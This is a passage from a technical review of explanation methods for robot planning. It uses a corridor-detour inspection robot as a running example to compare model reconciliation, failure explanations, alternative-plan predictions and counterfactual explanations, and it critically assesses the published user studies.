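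Korpan and colleagues tested WHY in a simulated 60-by-90-metre office, where the robot travelled to 230 destinations. WHY took less than 3 milliseconds on average to produce each explanation. The researchers chose the boundaries between phrases by looking through thousands of decisions. They had not yet tested the explanations with people.

WHY was designed for someone walking beside the robot, and it explains one turn or forward movement at a time. It would not explain the choice between corridors unless a designer made the corridors the options to be scored.

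### Correcting the person's model

Model reconciliation starts from the difference between what the robot and the person know, whereas the methods so far start from the robot's decision. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017), in *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, argue that a robot's plan puzzles people when it is the best plan in the robot's model but not in theirs. A model includes the starting situation, the goal, and the conditions, effects and cost of each action.

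Write M for the person's model, *p* for the robot's plan and E for a set of corrections taken from the robot's model. E explains the plan completely if:

cost of *p* in (M + E) = lowest cost of any plan in (M + E)

A *minimally complete explanation* is the smallest set of corrections to the person's model that makes the robot's plan the best one under that model. To find it, the software tries corrections one at a time, then in pairs, and so on. It plans again after each attempt and stops when the robot's plan comes out best.

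Suppose a supervisor who has heard nothing about an obstacle thinks the west corridor is certainly clear. They are also wrong about the robot's battery level, though the battery has enough charge for either route. The search would go like this:

| Correction | West | East | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 minutes | 10 minutes | West |
| Battery level | 4 minutes | 10 minutes | West |
| Chance of a west blockage: 0.7, not 0 | 11 minutes on average | 10 minutes | East |

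The robot explains, "There is a 0.7 chance that the west corridor is blocked", and does not mention the battery. If the supervisor also thought that a blocked trip took 12 minutes in total instead of 14, they would still estimate an average of only 9.6 minutes for the west route after the robot corrected the probability. The robot would then need a longer explanation that corrected both numbers.

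Chakraborti and colleagues' planner treats each fact as either true or false, so its correction would be "the west corridor is blocked", which overstates what the robot knows.

The shortest explanation may stop making sense once the person learns more about the robot. In Chakraborti and colleagues' example, a robot has to tuck in its arm and lower its body before it moves, and tucking in the arm also lowers the body. To explain the tucking, the robot need only say that it cannot move with its arm out. But if the person later learns that the body must also be low, they will wonder why the robot skipped that step. A longer explanation that covers the lowering would still make sense.

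Finding the shortest explanation can also be slow. On four block-stacking problems, the search took between 2 and 19 seconds when the models differed in three places, and between 48 seconds and almost two hours when they differed in ten. The software must replan for each combination of differences it tries, and the number of combinations can double with every extra difference.

Several explanations may also be equally short. If a locked door and a fallen pipe both closed the west corridor, either would explain the detour, but the supervisor might be able to unlock the door. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people value formally equivalent explanations differently.

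*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) reports a study in which students played a robot inside a disaster site. They had a correct map and a route, and they marked changes on a teammate's outdated map to show that the route was the best one. The 12 students with no limit on information mostly marked every difference between the maps. Another 10 were told to use as little information as possible, and most produced minimally complete explanations. This shows that people can find such explanations, but not that they would choose them without being asked. The students were also giving explanations, whereas a supervisor would receive them.

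### When the robot's model is wrong

In the corridor example, model reconciliation would make the supervisor's model worse. The supervisor correctly thinks the west corridor is clear, and the robot would replace this belief with its own mistaken one. The method only allows corrections that agree with the robot's model, which keeps the robot from inventing false explanations but not from passing on its own mistakes.

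*Bi-Directional Mental Model Reconciliation for Human-Robot Interaction with Large Language Models* proposes a remedy.

In this 2025 paper's framework, the robot and the person can each correct the other's model in ordinary language, and a large language model interprets the conversation. For example, a supervisor could tell the robot that an obstacle it has detected is steam, and the robot could plan again.

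The robot also has to know what the person believes. Chakraborti and colleagues assumed that it did. According to *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* (2026), by 2018 researchers had developed explanations that work for several possible models of the person at once. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) argues that people cannot realistically give a robot their entire mental model. Its system uses a language model to predict, from the person's question, where their model differs from the robot's. "Why didn't you take the shorter corridor?" suggests that the supervisor thinks the west corridor is clear, although they might have forgotten a blockage they once knew about.

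A robot can sometimes avoid the need for an explanation by following the plan the person expects. In the corridor, this would take one minute longer on average by the robot's estimate, but on this occasion it would have saved six minutes.

### What each method requires

| Method | What the robot needs | Its answer in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Program trace | A BDI program, a log of its beliefs, plans and actions, and a dictionary of terms | "I had the goal of reading the gauge and believed the west corridor was blocked." |
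| Contrastive answer | A goal-plan tree, a record of which conditions held, and a foil | "The west corridor was blocked and the east corridor was open." |
| Links between steps | A plan that lists the conditions and effects of each action | "Walking east gets me to the gauge, so that I can read it." |
| Advisers | Each adviser's score for every option | "I wanted to keep away from obstacles, although this route is longer." |
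| Model reconciliation | Its own planning model, an estimate of the supervisor's, and a planner it can run again | "There is a 0.7 chance that the west corridor is blocked." |

### Explanations that help people repair a task

When a robot gets stuck, its goals don't explain the failure, so a person who wants to help needs to know the cause. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2021) tested which information helps people without technical training. A simulated robot had to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. It could fail from any of six causes, each with one solution.

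The researchers recruited 80 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded 10 who identified every failure correctly before receiving any explanations. The other 70 watched animated snapshots of failures and picked the cause and the solution. They did this for six failures without an explanation, then for twelve more with the kind of explanation their group received. For a hidden object, the explanations were roughly as follows:

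| Information | Explanation |
|---|---|
| None | No explanation |
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object. |
| Action and context | It could not find the object because something is hiding it. |
| Action and history | It finished scanning the area but could not find the object. |
| Action, context and history | It finished scanning the area but could not find the object because something is hiding it. |

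Das and colleagues measured how much each person improved between the two rounds. Explanations with context improved people's ability to identify the cause significantly more than no explanation (p = 0.001) or the failed action alone (p = 0.014). They also improved people's ability to choose the solution more than no explanation did (p = 0.007). People can learn what to move from "something is hiding the object", but not from "could not find the object", which only describes the failure.

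Das and colleagues recommend that explanations include both context and history, but the evidence for history is weaker. They report that explanations with history did better than no explanation, but half of those explanations also contained context. They do not report a significant advantage for adding history to an explanation that already has context.

When a failure was inside the robot's hardware or software, where people could not see it in the pictures, the fullest explanations significantly improved their choice of solution compared with no explanation (p = 0.044). No type of explanation significantly improved their choices for visible failures, perhaps because they could often see what to do. A remote supervisor sees less than these participants did, so more failures would be invisible to them. However, the participants only chose solutions and did not supervise the robot or carry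 out the repairs.

In a second study with 41 people, a neural network wrote the explanations from data about the robot and its surroundings. The network was trained on kitchen scenes, but participants saw failures in an office. Its explanations helped people identify the causes significantly more than no explanation did, and did not differ significantly from explanations the researchers wrote. With only 12 to 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the network's explanations and the researchers'. Das and colleagues also trained ten versions of the network and picked the one that did best on the office scenes, so it would probably do worse in a new building.

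The network learned explanations for six known causes, and Das and colleagues left unknown errors to future work. A similar system trained only on pallets and locked doors would have no explanation for a corridor full of steam, and might confidently give a wrong one.

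## Explaining what would happen under another plan

A supervisor who knows why the robot went east may still want to know what would have happened if it had gone west. To answer, the robot predicts the result of that plan in the same situation and compares it with the result of the plan it followed.

The robot's earlier answer of 11 minutes for the west corridor is a weighted average of the times for a clear and a blocked corridor. If *p* is the chance of a blockage, the expected time is:

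west = 4 × (1 − *p*) + 14 × *p* = 4 + 10*p* minutes

When *p* is 0.7, this is one minute longer than the east corridor takes.

The answer also depends on when the other plan would start. The 11 minutes assume that the robot went west from the beginning, which is the comparison a supervisor needs when reviewing the decision. A supervisor who is deciding whether to step in needs to know what would happen if the robot turned back now. If the supervisor asks this a minute after the turn, the robot has to add a minute for getting back, so it would predict 12 minutes by the west corridor, against the 9 it still needs by the east.

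### What the average hides

The robot estimates that going west would take 4 minutes three times in ten and 14 minutes seven times in ten, for an average of 11 minutes, compared with 10 minutes going east. If the supervisor needs the reading within 12 minutes, the west corridor is a bad choice because it will probably take too long. If they need it within 5 minutes, only the west corridor could be fast enough. The supervisor can't tell either of these things from the average, so the robot should give both possible times and their probabilities.

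The average also doesn't show that the scanner was wrong. The trip would actually have taken 4 minutes, so the robot's prediction is 7 minutes too high. A sensor model that accounted for steam would have left the chance of a blockage at 0.25, and the formula would have given 6.5 minutes. The false belief therefore accounts for 4.5 minutes of the error. The other 2.5 minutes come from ordinary uncertainty, because even an accurate sensor model would not have ruled out a blockage.

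### Turning a suggestion into a constraint

The corridor example has only two plans. In most tasks, a person's suggestion covers a single step, and the robot has to compute how the rest of the plan would change. The method by Krarup and colleagues turns the suggestion into a constraint and uses the robot's own planner to compute those changes.

The person picks a type of question from a menu, such as why the plan does not include a certain action, and fills in the details. Once the planner finds a plan that meets the constraint, the software checks that plan against the original model. It then shows the two plans side by side with their costs, using colours to mark actions that are new, missing or at a different time. The person can then question either plan.

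In the researchers' example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry have to deliver two pallets to different shelves. A robot has to set up each shelf before a pallet can go on it. In the original plan, which takes 20 minutes, Tom sets up the shelves and Jerry carries both pallets. But Tom passes pallet 2 early on, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't load it.

To force this action into the plan, the software invents a fact, "Tom has loaded pallet 2", which only that action can make true, and adds it to the goal. To forbid an action, it adds a fact that is true at the start and must still be true at the end, and makes the forbidden action delete it. These are the results for several suggestions:

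| Suggestion | Length of the new plan |
|---|---|
| Tom loads pallet 2 at some point | 23.5 minutes |
| Tom loads pallet 2 instead of setting up shelf 6 | No plan reaches the goal |
| Tom does not move from shelf 1 to shelf 2 | 23.5 minutes |
| Tom sets up shelf 4 | 23.0 minutes |
| Tom sets up shelf 4, and this contributes to the goal | 29.0 minutes |

The comparison can reveal a reason that is hard to see in the original plan. Tom's last move, from shelf 1 to shelf 2, looks pointless because Tom has finished its work. But if Tom stayed at shelf 1, it would block Jerry from delivering pallet 2 there, and the robots would need a slower plan.

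A suggestion can also lead to a better plan than the original, because planners often run out of time before they find the best one. Adding a constraint only rules plans out, so it can't improve the best possible plan, but it can lead the planner to a better plan than it found before. When Krarup and colleagues added randomly generated constraints to standard test problems, the planner found better plans for many of the harder ones. One constraint shortened a plan by about a third. A supervisor's question can therefore expose a weakness in the planner as well as a gap in the supervisor's understanding.

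The constraints cover seven types of question, based on what 15 people asked about plans in three scenarios. Of their 168 questions, 157 began with "why", a far higher share than among Wachowiak and colleagues' household-robot questions. These participants already knew the robots' rules and had a plan to inspect, so they probably had less to ask about "what" and "how". Krarup and colleagues class 151 of the questions as contrastive, but 75 of these only asked why an action was in the plan. For those questions, the software treats leaving the action out as the foil.

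### Ambiguous and impossible suggestions

"Tom should load pallet 2" could mean either of the first two suggestions in the table. If Tom can load it at any point, the plan takes 23.5 minutes. If Tom has to load it instead of setting up shelf 6, the robots get stuck, because both are then holding pallets that they can only put down on a shelf that is ready, and a robot holding a pallet can't set up a shelf. The software therefore has to ask which version the person means, or at least state which one it has assumed.

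A planner can also follow a suggestion in a way that serves no purpose. When the constraint requires only that Tom set up shelf 4, he does so and the robots never use the shelf. Krarup and colleagues wrote a stricter constraint requiring the action to contribute to the goal. In the resulting plan, Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again, which technically meets the requirement. The inspection robot could likewise satisfy "use the west corridor" by walking a few metres into it, turning round and going east. "Reach the gauge through the west corridor" would rule that out.

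If the planner finds no plan, the suggestion may be impossible or the planner may need longer. In Krarup and colleagues' tests, the planner found no plan for 86 of 840 restricted problems within the time limit, which was three minutes for most of them. The researchers could not tell whether those 86 had solutions. Without a proof that no plan exists, an accurate answer would be "I found no way to do that in three minutes" rather than "that is impossible".

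When a suggested plan is impossible, the person needs to know what prevents it. *EAGER*, a set of research slides by Srivastava, proposes giving the least information that shows why the plan fails. The robot starts with a simplified model of the task in which the person's plan would work, then looks for the smallest addition that rules the plan out. In one example, a robot says it will change its gripper before fetching a package, and the user asks why it doesn't fetch the package first. If the current gripper is too small for the package, the robot only has to say so.

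### Suggestions drawn as paths

Some suggestions, such as a different path around a table, are easier to draw than to describe. *Towards providing explanations for robot motion planning* (Brandão, Canal and colleagues, 2021) presents software that compares a robot's path with one the user expected. The user specifies the expected path by setting a few positions for the robot to pass through. The robot's own path comes from a motion planner, which looks for the path that best meets its objective while satisfying every constraint, such as avoiding collisions.

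People find it hard to draw a path that a robot can follow, so the software first checks B against the constraints. If B breaks one, the software looks for a similar path, C, that breaks none. C is the allowed path *x* that minimises:

cost(*x*) + α × Σₜ ‖*x*(t) − B(t)‖²

The sum measures how far *x* is from B at each step *t*, and α sets how much that distance matters. If α is too small, the planner may choose a low-cost path that looks little like the one the user drew. The software then reports that B is not feasible, suggests C instead, and compares the costs of A and C.

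The researchers tested this with a simulated Toyota robot reaching for a handle. On the path they drew, the robot approached the handle from the front but hit an object behind it. The software found a similar path without the collision and explained that the original path had a lower cost. It calculated cost from the squared changes in the robot's position between steps, which would mean little to most supervisors. An answer such as "the front approach needs larger movements" would be easier to use.

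Sometimes the planner has failed to find the user's path rather than rejected it. In another test, the planner had 10 seconds and sent the robot round one side of a table. When a user asked about the other side, the software ran the planner again until it found a path close to the suggested one, which took about 30 seconds. It explained that the planner would have found this path with a 30-second limit. The user has to wait for the longer search to get this answer.

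Brandão and colleagues showed four explanations to 29 roboticists with at least a year's experience of motion planning. The roboticists' median satisfaction with each was 6 out of 7, compared with 4 for the failure explanations from their usual planners. The comparison is loose because they rated specific examples in one case and their general impression of other software in the other. Two of the four examples explained failures and did not involve an alternative path. Three participants wanted the time-limit explanation to include why the other path took longer to find, for example because of a narrow passage.

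### How people rate the comparisons

Krarup and colleagues tested their software with 20 volunteers who imagined that they worked in Tom and Jerry's warehouse. Everyone could ask questions and see the alternative plans. For half of them, the software also highlighted the differences and costs. That half reported a median satisfaction of 4 out of 5, against 3 for the others, and asked more questions (5.1 on average, against 3.7).

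The reported difference is highly significant, but the p-value appears to have been calculated as if each person's answers to several statements were independent. Because both groups received alternative plans, the study shows only the benefit of highlighting differences, not of providing the plans themselves. Some participants wanted more than a comparison and asked for the logic behind each choice, or for an explanation in a sentence.

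Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, generated such sentences for a robot crossing a grid of squares. Each move succeeds with a probability of 0.9, and otherwise the robot stays where it is. At one square in their example, the robot can go east or south. It would need an average of 5.555 further moves from the eastern square, 9.999 from the southern one and 6.666 from its current position. The software combines these figures:

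east = 0.9 × 5.555 + 0.1 × 6.666 ≈ 5.67

south = 0.9 × 9.999 + 0.1 × 6.666 ≈ 9.67

Going south would therefore add about four moves. Because the choice makes a difference, the software marks the square as critical. It can then shorten an explanation of the whole route by covering only critical squares.

Chen and colleagues recruited 100 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Each looked at three maps with a route marked and rated seven versions of the explanation for understanding and trust. "We move east at grid 10 because it leads to the shortest route" scored higher on both than the same sentence without the reason. Explaining instead that the move left the most flexible future route also improved understanding but added little trust.

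Covering only the critical squares saved time but reduced understanding compared with listing every move. When asked to choose, 58% preferred the full list and 26% the shorter one. The researchers expected that combining critical squares with both kinds of reason would improve understanding. It did not, but people spent less time on this version than on the full list. The paper's abstract is more positive, saying that contrastive explanations improve understanding and trust while reducing effort.

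The times are also hard to interpret. They include answering the survey questions as well as reading, and they varied widely for the full list, so a few slow participants may have raised its average. More importantly, participants read that east was shortest but not that south would have added four moves, so the study did not test whether predicting the result of another plan helps.

Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, gave people a figure for each action. Their robots had learned by trial and error to estimate each action's Q-value, which is the total future reward the robot can expect after taking it. In one scene, a small humanoid robot goes left on its way to a table, and someone asks why it did not go right. The technical answer gives the Q-values, which are 0.621 for right and 0.744 for left.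 The other answer gives the probability of reaching the table, which is 89.7% for right and 95.8% for left.

The researchers recruited 228 people through Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 183, excluding those who finished in under five minutes. Participants saw pictures or videos of a robot before and after each of eight actions, and rated one explanation per action for usefulness from 0 to 10. They did not supervise the robots or have to act on the explanations.

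| Knowledge of machine learning | Q-values | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| Low (84 people) | 1.94 | 7.56 |
| High (22 people) | 7.33 | 8.36 |

The significance tests compare each type of explanation with the middle of the scale rather than with the other type, but the gap among non-experts is large enough to leave little doubt. The evidence that non-experts prefer explanations comparing two actions is weaker. They gave probability explanations an average rating of 7.88 when the explanations compared two actions and 7.25 when they covered only one. However, the two forms always explained different actions, so the scenes may account for the difference.

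A percentage is easier to understand than a Q-value, but it may not be a measured success rate. One of the methods Cruz and colleagues used converts the Q-value directly:

probability ≈ ½ × log₁₀(Q-value / total reward) + 1

With a total reward of 1, the formula converts a Q-value of 0.621 to 0.897, the 89.7% in the example. Learned Q-values often fall as the number of steps to the goal rises, so the formula can give a longer route a lower probability of success even when the route is only slower. Participants could not check the percentages, so a high usefulness rating does not show that the percentages were accurate.

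### What the robot needs

Marfil and colleagues found far fewer methods for explaining plans that a robot never carried out than for those it did. To predict the result of another plan, a robot needs a model that covers actions it did not take. A planner's model is suitable because it lists the conditions, effects and durations of all available actions. Srivastava describes a very simple form of the question, in which a person gives the robot a starting state and a list of actions, and the robot predicts how many it could complete and what state it would end up in. Any robot with a simulator or a planning model can answer this form of the question.

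A model learned from the robot's own records is least reliable for plans the robot avoids. Yang, Sun and Zhao (2026) point out in *WhatIf* that a robot that always makes the same choice in a given situation collects no evidence about the alternatives. If the inspection robot turns east after every scanner alarm, it will never learn how often the west corridor was clear.

Records can also mislead if people make choices based on information the robot does not log. Suppose staff send the robot west after an alarm only when they have seen that the corridor is clear. Every recorded trip west after an alarm would then take 4 minutes, and the robot would underestimate the time needed when nobody had checked the corridor.

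The robot also needs to compare the plans using a measure that suits the decision. For the corridor supervisor, minutes are more useful than the probability of success, because the robot can reach the gauge by either route. If the steam could damage the robot, the comparison would also have to include that risk.

Finally, the robot has to answer in time. In Krarup and colleagues' tests, the median extra planning time was under four seconds for every problem, though one constraint added almost two minutes. In the corridor example, the supervisor has three minutes to act on the answer. After *t* minutes in the east corridor, going back and taking the clear west corridor would take *t* + 4 minutes, and continuing would take 10 − *t*. The two times are equal when *t* is 3, and turning back after that would save no time.

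### When the model is wrong

The main objection to alternative-plan explanations is that they are subject to every error in the robot's model. Suppose a robot takes a detour because it wrongly believes the west corridor is blocked. A supervisor who doubts the decision and asks about the west corridor will get an estimate based on the same false belief, which will make the detour look sensible. People can also rarely check the estimate, since the robot did not take the other route.

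Yang and colleagues simulate the plans they compare under the same physical conditions, so an error that affects both plans equally cancels out of the difference. If the inspection robot's predictions left out the two minutes needed to read the gauge, both routes would take two minutes longer than predicted, and the east corridor would still be one minute faster on average. Sharing the conditions also multiplies the variance of the estimated difference by 1 − ρ, where ρ is the correlation between the two plans' results, so a correlation of 0.9 reduces the variance to a tenth. The false belief about a blockage does not cancel out, because it adds time only to the west route.

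One reply to the objection is that the robot can state its assumptions and uncertainty for the supervisor to correct. The robot might say, "Going west would have taken 4 minutes if the corridor was clear and 14 if it was blocked. I put the chance of a blockage at 0.7, based on one laser reading." A supervisor who knows about the steam can replace 0.7 with 0 and get an estimate of 4 minutes.

A plan may depend on hundreds of assumptions, and listing them all would make the important ones hard to find. The robot could instead vary each assumption and report only those whose change would reverse the comparison. The east corridor would stop being faster on average if the chance of a blockage were below 0.6, or if a blocked trip took less than about 12.6 minutes. Changing the robot's walking speed would not reverse the result, because it affects both routes in the same proportion.

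The reply works only if the robot can state the wrong assumption and the supervisor knows it is wrong. The inspection robot can't warn that it has ignored steam, and a supervisor who hasn't heard about the valve has no reason to change the 0.7. None of the studies by Krarup, Chen, Cruz and their colleagues tested whether people notice a wrong prediction, so they provide no direct evidence that stating assumptions helps people notice one.

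The robot could also test its own beliefs before making the prediction. Marfil and colleagues describe a proposal for robots with an internal simulator. In their example, a robot drops a box after hitting an unseen pothole. The robot simulates the event with different possible causes and keeps the one whose simulated sensor readings best match the real ones. The inspection robot could compare its scans with simulations of a pallet and of steam, if someone had included steam among the possible causes.

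### Learned simulators

A simulator that a robot learns from experience, often called a world model, can predict the results of actions without hand-written rules. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that records of what happened are not enough for such a model to work out how another action would have turned out on a particular occasion. Suppose a robot makes one trip a day, through either the east or the west corridor, and its records show that each corridor is slow on half of all days. The records would look the same whether the corridors were slow on the same days or on opposite days, so a slow trip through the east corridor would not show whether the west corridor would have been slow too.

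For many physical systems, *Counterfactual World Models* offers a way round this, which is to start from the outcome that did occur:

other outcome ≈ observed outcome + (prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken)

In one example, an unseen current pushes a boat off course. The boat's final position shows how far the current pushed it, and the model predicts the effect of steering differently. In four simulated environments, the standard models' predictions explained 38% to 46% of the variation in the true outcomes, and using the observed outcome to correct them raised this to between 86% and 96%. The corrected models also found an action that would have reached the goal in 35% to 69% of cases, compared with 14% to 23% for a planner that had the exact simulator but did not use the observed outcome.

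The correction works when the disturbance affects both actions similarly. Suppose the inspection robot took 12 minutes by the east corridor instead of 10. If it spent the extra two minutes waiting for the gauge to settle, a clear trip west would have taken 4 + 2 = 6 minutes, as the formula predicts. If a worn joint made every step a fifth slower, the trip would have taken 4.8 minutes, and the formula would be wrong. According to the paper, the method fails for disturbances that scale with the action and for sudden contacts. It also would not reveal the steam, because a walk through the east corridor provides no information about the west one.

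Yang and colleagues' WhatIf is designed for robot arms that handle objects. When the robot pushes a block, the model uses the block's movement to estimate properties such as its mass and friction. It keeps these estimates fixed while it simulates a different push or a grasp, and recalculates which objects would touch. It also estimates how likely switching to another plan is to make the result worse, and rejects plans for which this probability is too high, even if they are better on average. The inspection robot estimates that switching to the west corridor would make the trip longer 70% of the time.

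Other systems produce a video of the predicted result. *WoW* (2025) shows a robot lifting a blue block, then generates a new video from a revised written description in which the block is "far beyond the robot's lifting capacity". In the new video, the gripper strains while the block stays on the table. The revision changes the situation, not the robot's plan. It also gives away the outcome, so the video illustrates a result the user has already supplied. A video of the inspection robot meeting a pallet in the west corridor would be wrong, even though it could look just as realistic.

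A good simulator is also of little use if the robot's decision-making software does not use it properly. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026) gives AI agents a world model that they can call before acting. In one example, an agent controlling a robot arm is unsure which of two cubes is at a given position, so it simulates picking up the cube there to see its colour. The agents generally failed to benefit from these simulations, though more capable agents have appeared since.

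*Planning Takes More Than Token Prediction* (2026), a benchmark for AI models that plan physical tasks, includes criteria for judging predictions. An answer should use the condition in the question, give a specific outcome and explain how the condition leads to that outcome. It should not offer advice on recovery in place of a prediction, so "I can turn back if you like" would fail as an answer to the corridor supervisor. "Going west would probably have taken 14 minutes, because I would have had to turn back at the obstacle" has the right form, but its outcome would count as wrong on a benchmark if the reference answer was 4 minutes.

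Robots that try out plans in a simulator also need to keep those trials separate from real events. *EMPIRIC* (2026) instructs its agent, which builds and corrects its own simulator, to do this in its journal, and to record the options it compared, the hypotheses it rejected and any uncertainty it could not resolve. With a similar record, the inspection robot could tell its supervisor that it had considered the west corridor, without later reporting the simulated walk as a real one.

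## Explaining what the robot would do in another situation

A situation counterfactual is a description of what the robot would have done if the world, or its beliefs about the world, had been different. It can explain a past action if it identifies a change that would have led the robot to act differently. A supervisor can also use it to predict how the robot will behave.

### The corridor threshold

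The inspection robot takes the route it expects to be faster. If *p* is the chance of a blockage, the west corridor takes an average of 4 + 10*p* minutes, and the east corridor takes 10. West is therefore the better choice when:

4 + 10*p* < 10, so *p* < 0.6

The robot can say, "I went east because I put the chance of a blockage at 0.7. If I had put it below 0.6, I would have gone west." The supervisor needs the second sentence to know how close the decision was.

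The explanation has to be about what the robot believed. "If the west corridor had been clear, I would have gone west" is false, because the corridor was clear and the robot still went east.

To predict its later behaviour, the robot can run its decision software on invented inputs without acting on the result:

| Hypothetical scan | Chance of a blockage | Average time going west | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
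| Detects nothing | 0.06 | 4.6 minutes | West |
| Detects an obstacle | 0.7 | 11 minutes | East |
| Detects an obstacle twice, treated as independent evidence | 0.94 | 13.4 minutes | East |
| Detects an obstacle, with a sensor model that allows for steam | 0.25 | 6.5 minutes | West |

A supervisor who knows about the valve can work out from the second row that the robot will make the same detour whenever steam sets off the scanner.

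The threshold applies only to this trip. If the east corridor took 12 minutes, the robot would go west at any probability below 0.8. A supervisor who had memorised the 0.6 threshold would predict the wrong route at 0.7, so the robot should recalculate the threshold for each new task.

### Choosing which change to mention

Several other changes would also have sent the robot west:

- The scanner detected nothing.
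- The robot's starting estimate of a blockage was below 0.18 instead of 0.25.
- The scanner's false-alarm rate in the sensor model was above 0.19 instead of 0.12.
- The east corridor took more than 11 minutes.

All four statements are true, but they are useful to different people. For example, an engineer can correct the false-alarm rate, but a supervisor cannot change the length of a corridor. Marfil and colleagues report that examples of counterfactual explanations usually emphasise changes the recipient can make, and that both the imagined situation and the imagined action should be physically possible.

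Software that searches for a counterfactual usually prefers the smallest change, but the sizes of changes to different quantities are hard to compare. For example, a designer has to decide how to weigh probabilities against minutes before the software can determine whether lowering the starting estimate by 0.07 is a smaller change than adding a minute to the east route.

People may not want the smallest change. In a pilot study with 20 online workers, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that people preferred the closest explanation in only 64% of cases. The paper is about automated decisions, such as those on credit applications, where some changes are much harder to make than others.

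Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, use five criteria to choose a counterfactual for smart buildings, where simple rules control lights, blinds and doors. The criteria would also work for a robot:

| Criterion | Preferred change | In the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Controllability | One the person can make | Telling the robot about the steam |
| Sparsity | Few separate changes | Altering one belief |
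| Temporality | Something recent | The latest scan, not last month's map |
| Proximity | Few side effects | Correcting one reading, not a setting that affects every trip |
| Abnormality | Undoing something unusual | The obstacle reading, if the corridor is normally clear |

Their software first discards changes that nobody can make, unless those are the only candidates. It then ranks the remaining changes on the other four criteria and describes the highest-ranked one in a sentence.

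In one of their examples, Alice enters her living room, expecting it to be dark, and finds the lamp on. Two rules are keeping it on, one because it is after 5 p.m. and the other because the sun has set. The software can't suggest changing the time or the weather, so it explains that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. This doesn't help Alice much, because she wants to be in the room. The explanation also appears to be false, because the sunset rule has priority over the rule that switches the lamp off in an empty room. The mistake may be only in the example, but running the rules again with the proposed change would have caught it.

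### Searching a behaviour tree

*Temporal Counterfactual Explanations of Behaviour Tree Decisions* includes this check in the search. A behaviour tree controls a robot by sending a signal, called a tick, at regular intervals from the top of the tree down through its branches. Each part that receives the tick returns success, failure or "still running".

The branches end in *conditions*, which check a fact, and *actions*, which do something. Two kinds of control node connect them. A *sequence* runs its children from left to right and stops at the first one that does not succeed. A *fallback* also runs them in order, but moves to the next child only when the previous one fails.

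A tree for the inspection robot could look like this:

- Fallback
  - Sequence
    - Condition: is the chance of a west blockage below 0.6?
    - Action: walk west
  - Action: walk east

On the day of the steam, the tick would travel through it as follows:

1. The fallback passes the tick to the sequence, which passes it to the condition.
2. The chance of a blockage is 0.7, so the condition fails.
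3. The sequence reports failure without ever reaching "walk west".
4. The fallback moves on to "walk east", which reports that it is still running.

To answer "why didn't you walk west?", the software builds a causal model of the tree. The model records what determines whether each part of the tree runs and what that part reports. The software then changes, one at a time, each thing that could have influenced "walk west" and recalculates the consequences. If "walk west" would then run, the change is a valid counterfactual. If no single change works, the software tries pairs, then larger combinations up to a set limit.

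In this tree, either of two changes alone would have made the robot walk west: the condition succeeding, or the chance of a blockage being below 0.6. The first change produces the explanation "I did not walk west because the check on the west corridor failed", which is accurate but gives the supervisor almost no information.

A developer can add knowledge about the world to the model, for instance that the chance of a blockage depends on the scanner reading. The search would then also find "if the scanner had detected nothing". It could not find "if there had been no steam" unless the developer had included steam in the model.

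The software tests continuous quantities in steps, which limits its precision. With steps of 0.1, it would report that the robot would have gone west at "0.5 or lower", although 0.59 would have been low enough.

The robot must also log every change in its state and the result of every part of the tree that runs, so the software can restore the situation at the moment in question. A supervisor can then follow up by asking, for example, why the probability was 0.7, and trace the answer back through earlier ticks.

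To test the method, the researchers ran randomly generated trees twice, changing one fact about the starting situation for the second run. The robot's behaviour differed in 687 of 1,800 comparisons. When asked to explain the first difference, the software included the changed fact in its answers in all 687 cases, always in under half a second.

It also succeeded in all 196 usable comparisons on a larger tree for a simulated robot that runs memory exercises. Two language models given the same information found the changed fact in 6% to 53% of cases, depending on the model and the instructions. Both were small models that ran on a single computer, so the result is weak evidence of how the best models of late 2026 would perform.

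The software returns every valid answer of the smallest size. For the memory exercises, it returned about ten on average and as many as 37. The method does not rank them by how plausible or useful they are, and the researchers have not tested it with users.

The method's biggest limitation is that it assumes the same situation always produces the same result, which isn't true of real sensors. Even without steam, the inspection robot's scanner raises a false alarm in 12% of clear corridors, so the question "what would the scanner have detected if the corridor had been clear?" has no single answer.

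### Beliefs that come from a neural network

When a robot's beliefs come from a neural network, no written rule contains the threshold. The robot can still calculate how its beliefs would have had to differ for it to act differently, and roboticists have had a method for this in navigation since 2021.

A robot in an unfamiliar university building is looking for a place about 100 metres to its left. It can follow the hallway or enter a classroom. A network uses camera images to estimate how likely each option is to lead to the goal and how far the robot would have to travel. The planner then compares the expected travel distances for trying the classroom first and trying the hallway first, including the risk of having to turn back.

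If the robot enters the classroom and someone asks why it did not follow the hallway, the software adjusts the network in small steps. Each step shifts the estimates in the direction that most quickly closes the gap between the costs of the two choices, and the software stops when the hallway has the lower cost. The robot might then answer that it would have followed the hallway if it had thought the classroom was 10% likely to lead to the goal instead of 90%, and the hallway 95% likely instead of 75%.

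This answer makes the mistake easy to see, since most classrooms are dead ends. An engineer who agrees with the new estimates can fix the mistake by keeping the adjusted network. But the answer doesn't show what in the camera image made the classroom look promising. The percentages can also mislead, because a network trained to choose good routes may learn to overestimate some probabilities if that leads to better choices.

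### Simulating many versions of a traffic scene

*Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* presents CEMA, a method for explaining the actions of self-driving cars. CEMA simulates many versions of a scene and finds what tends to accompany the action, rather than looking for one small change.

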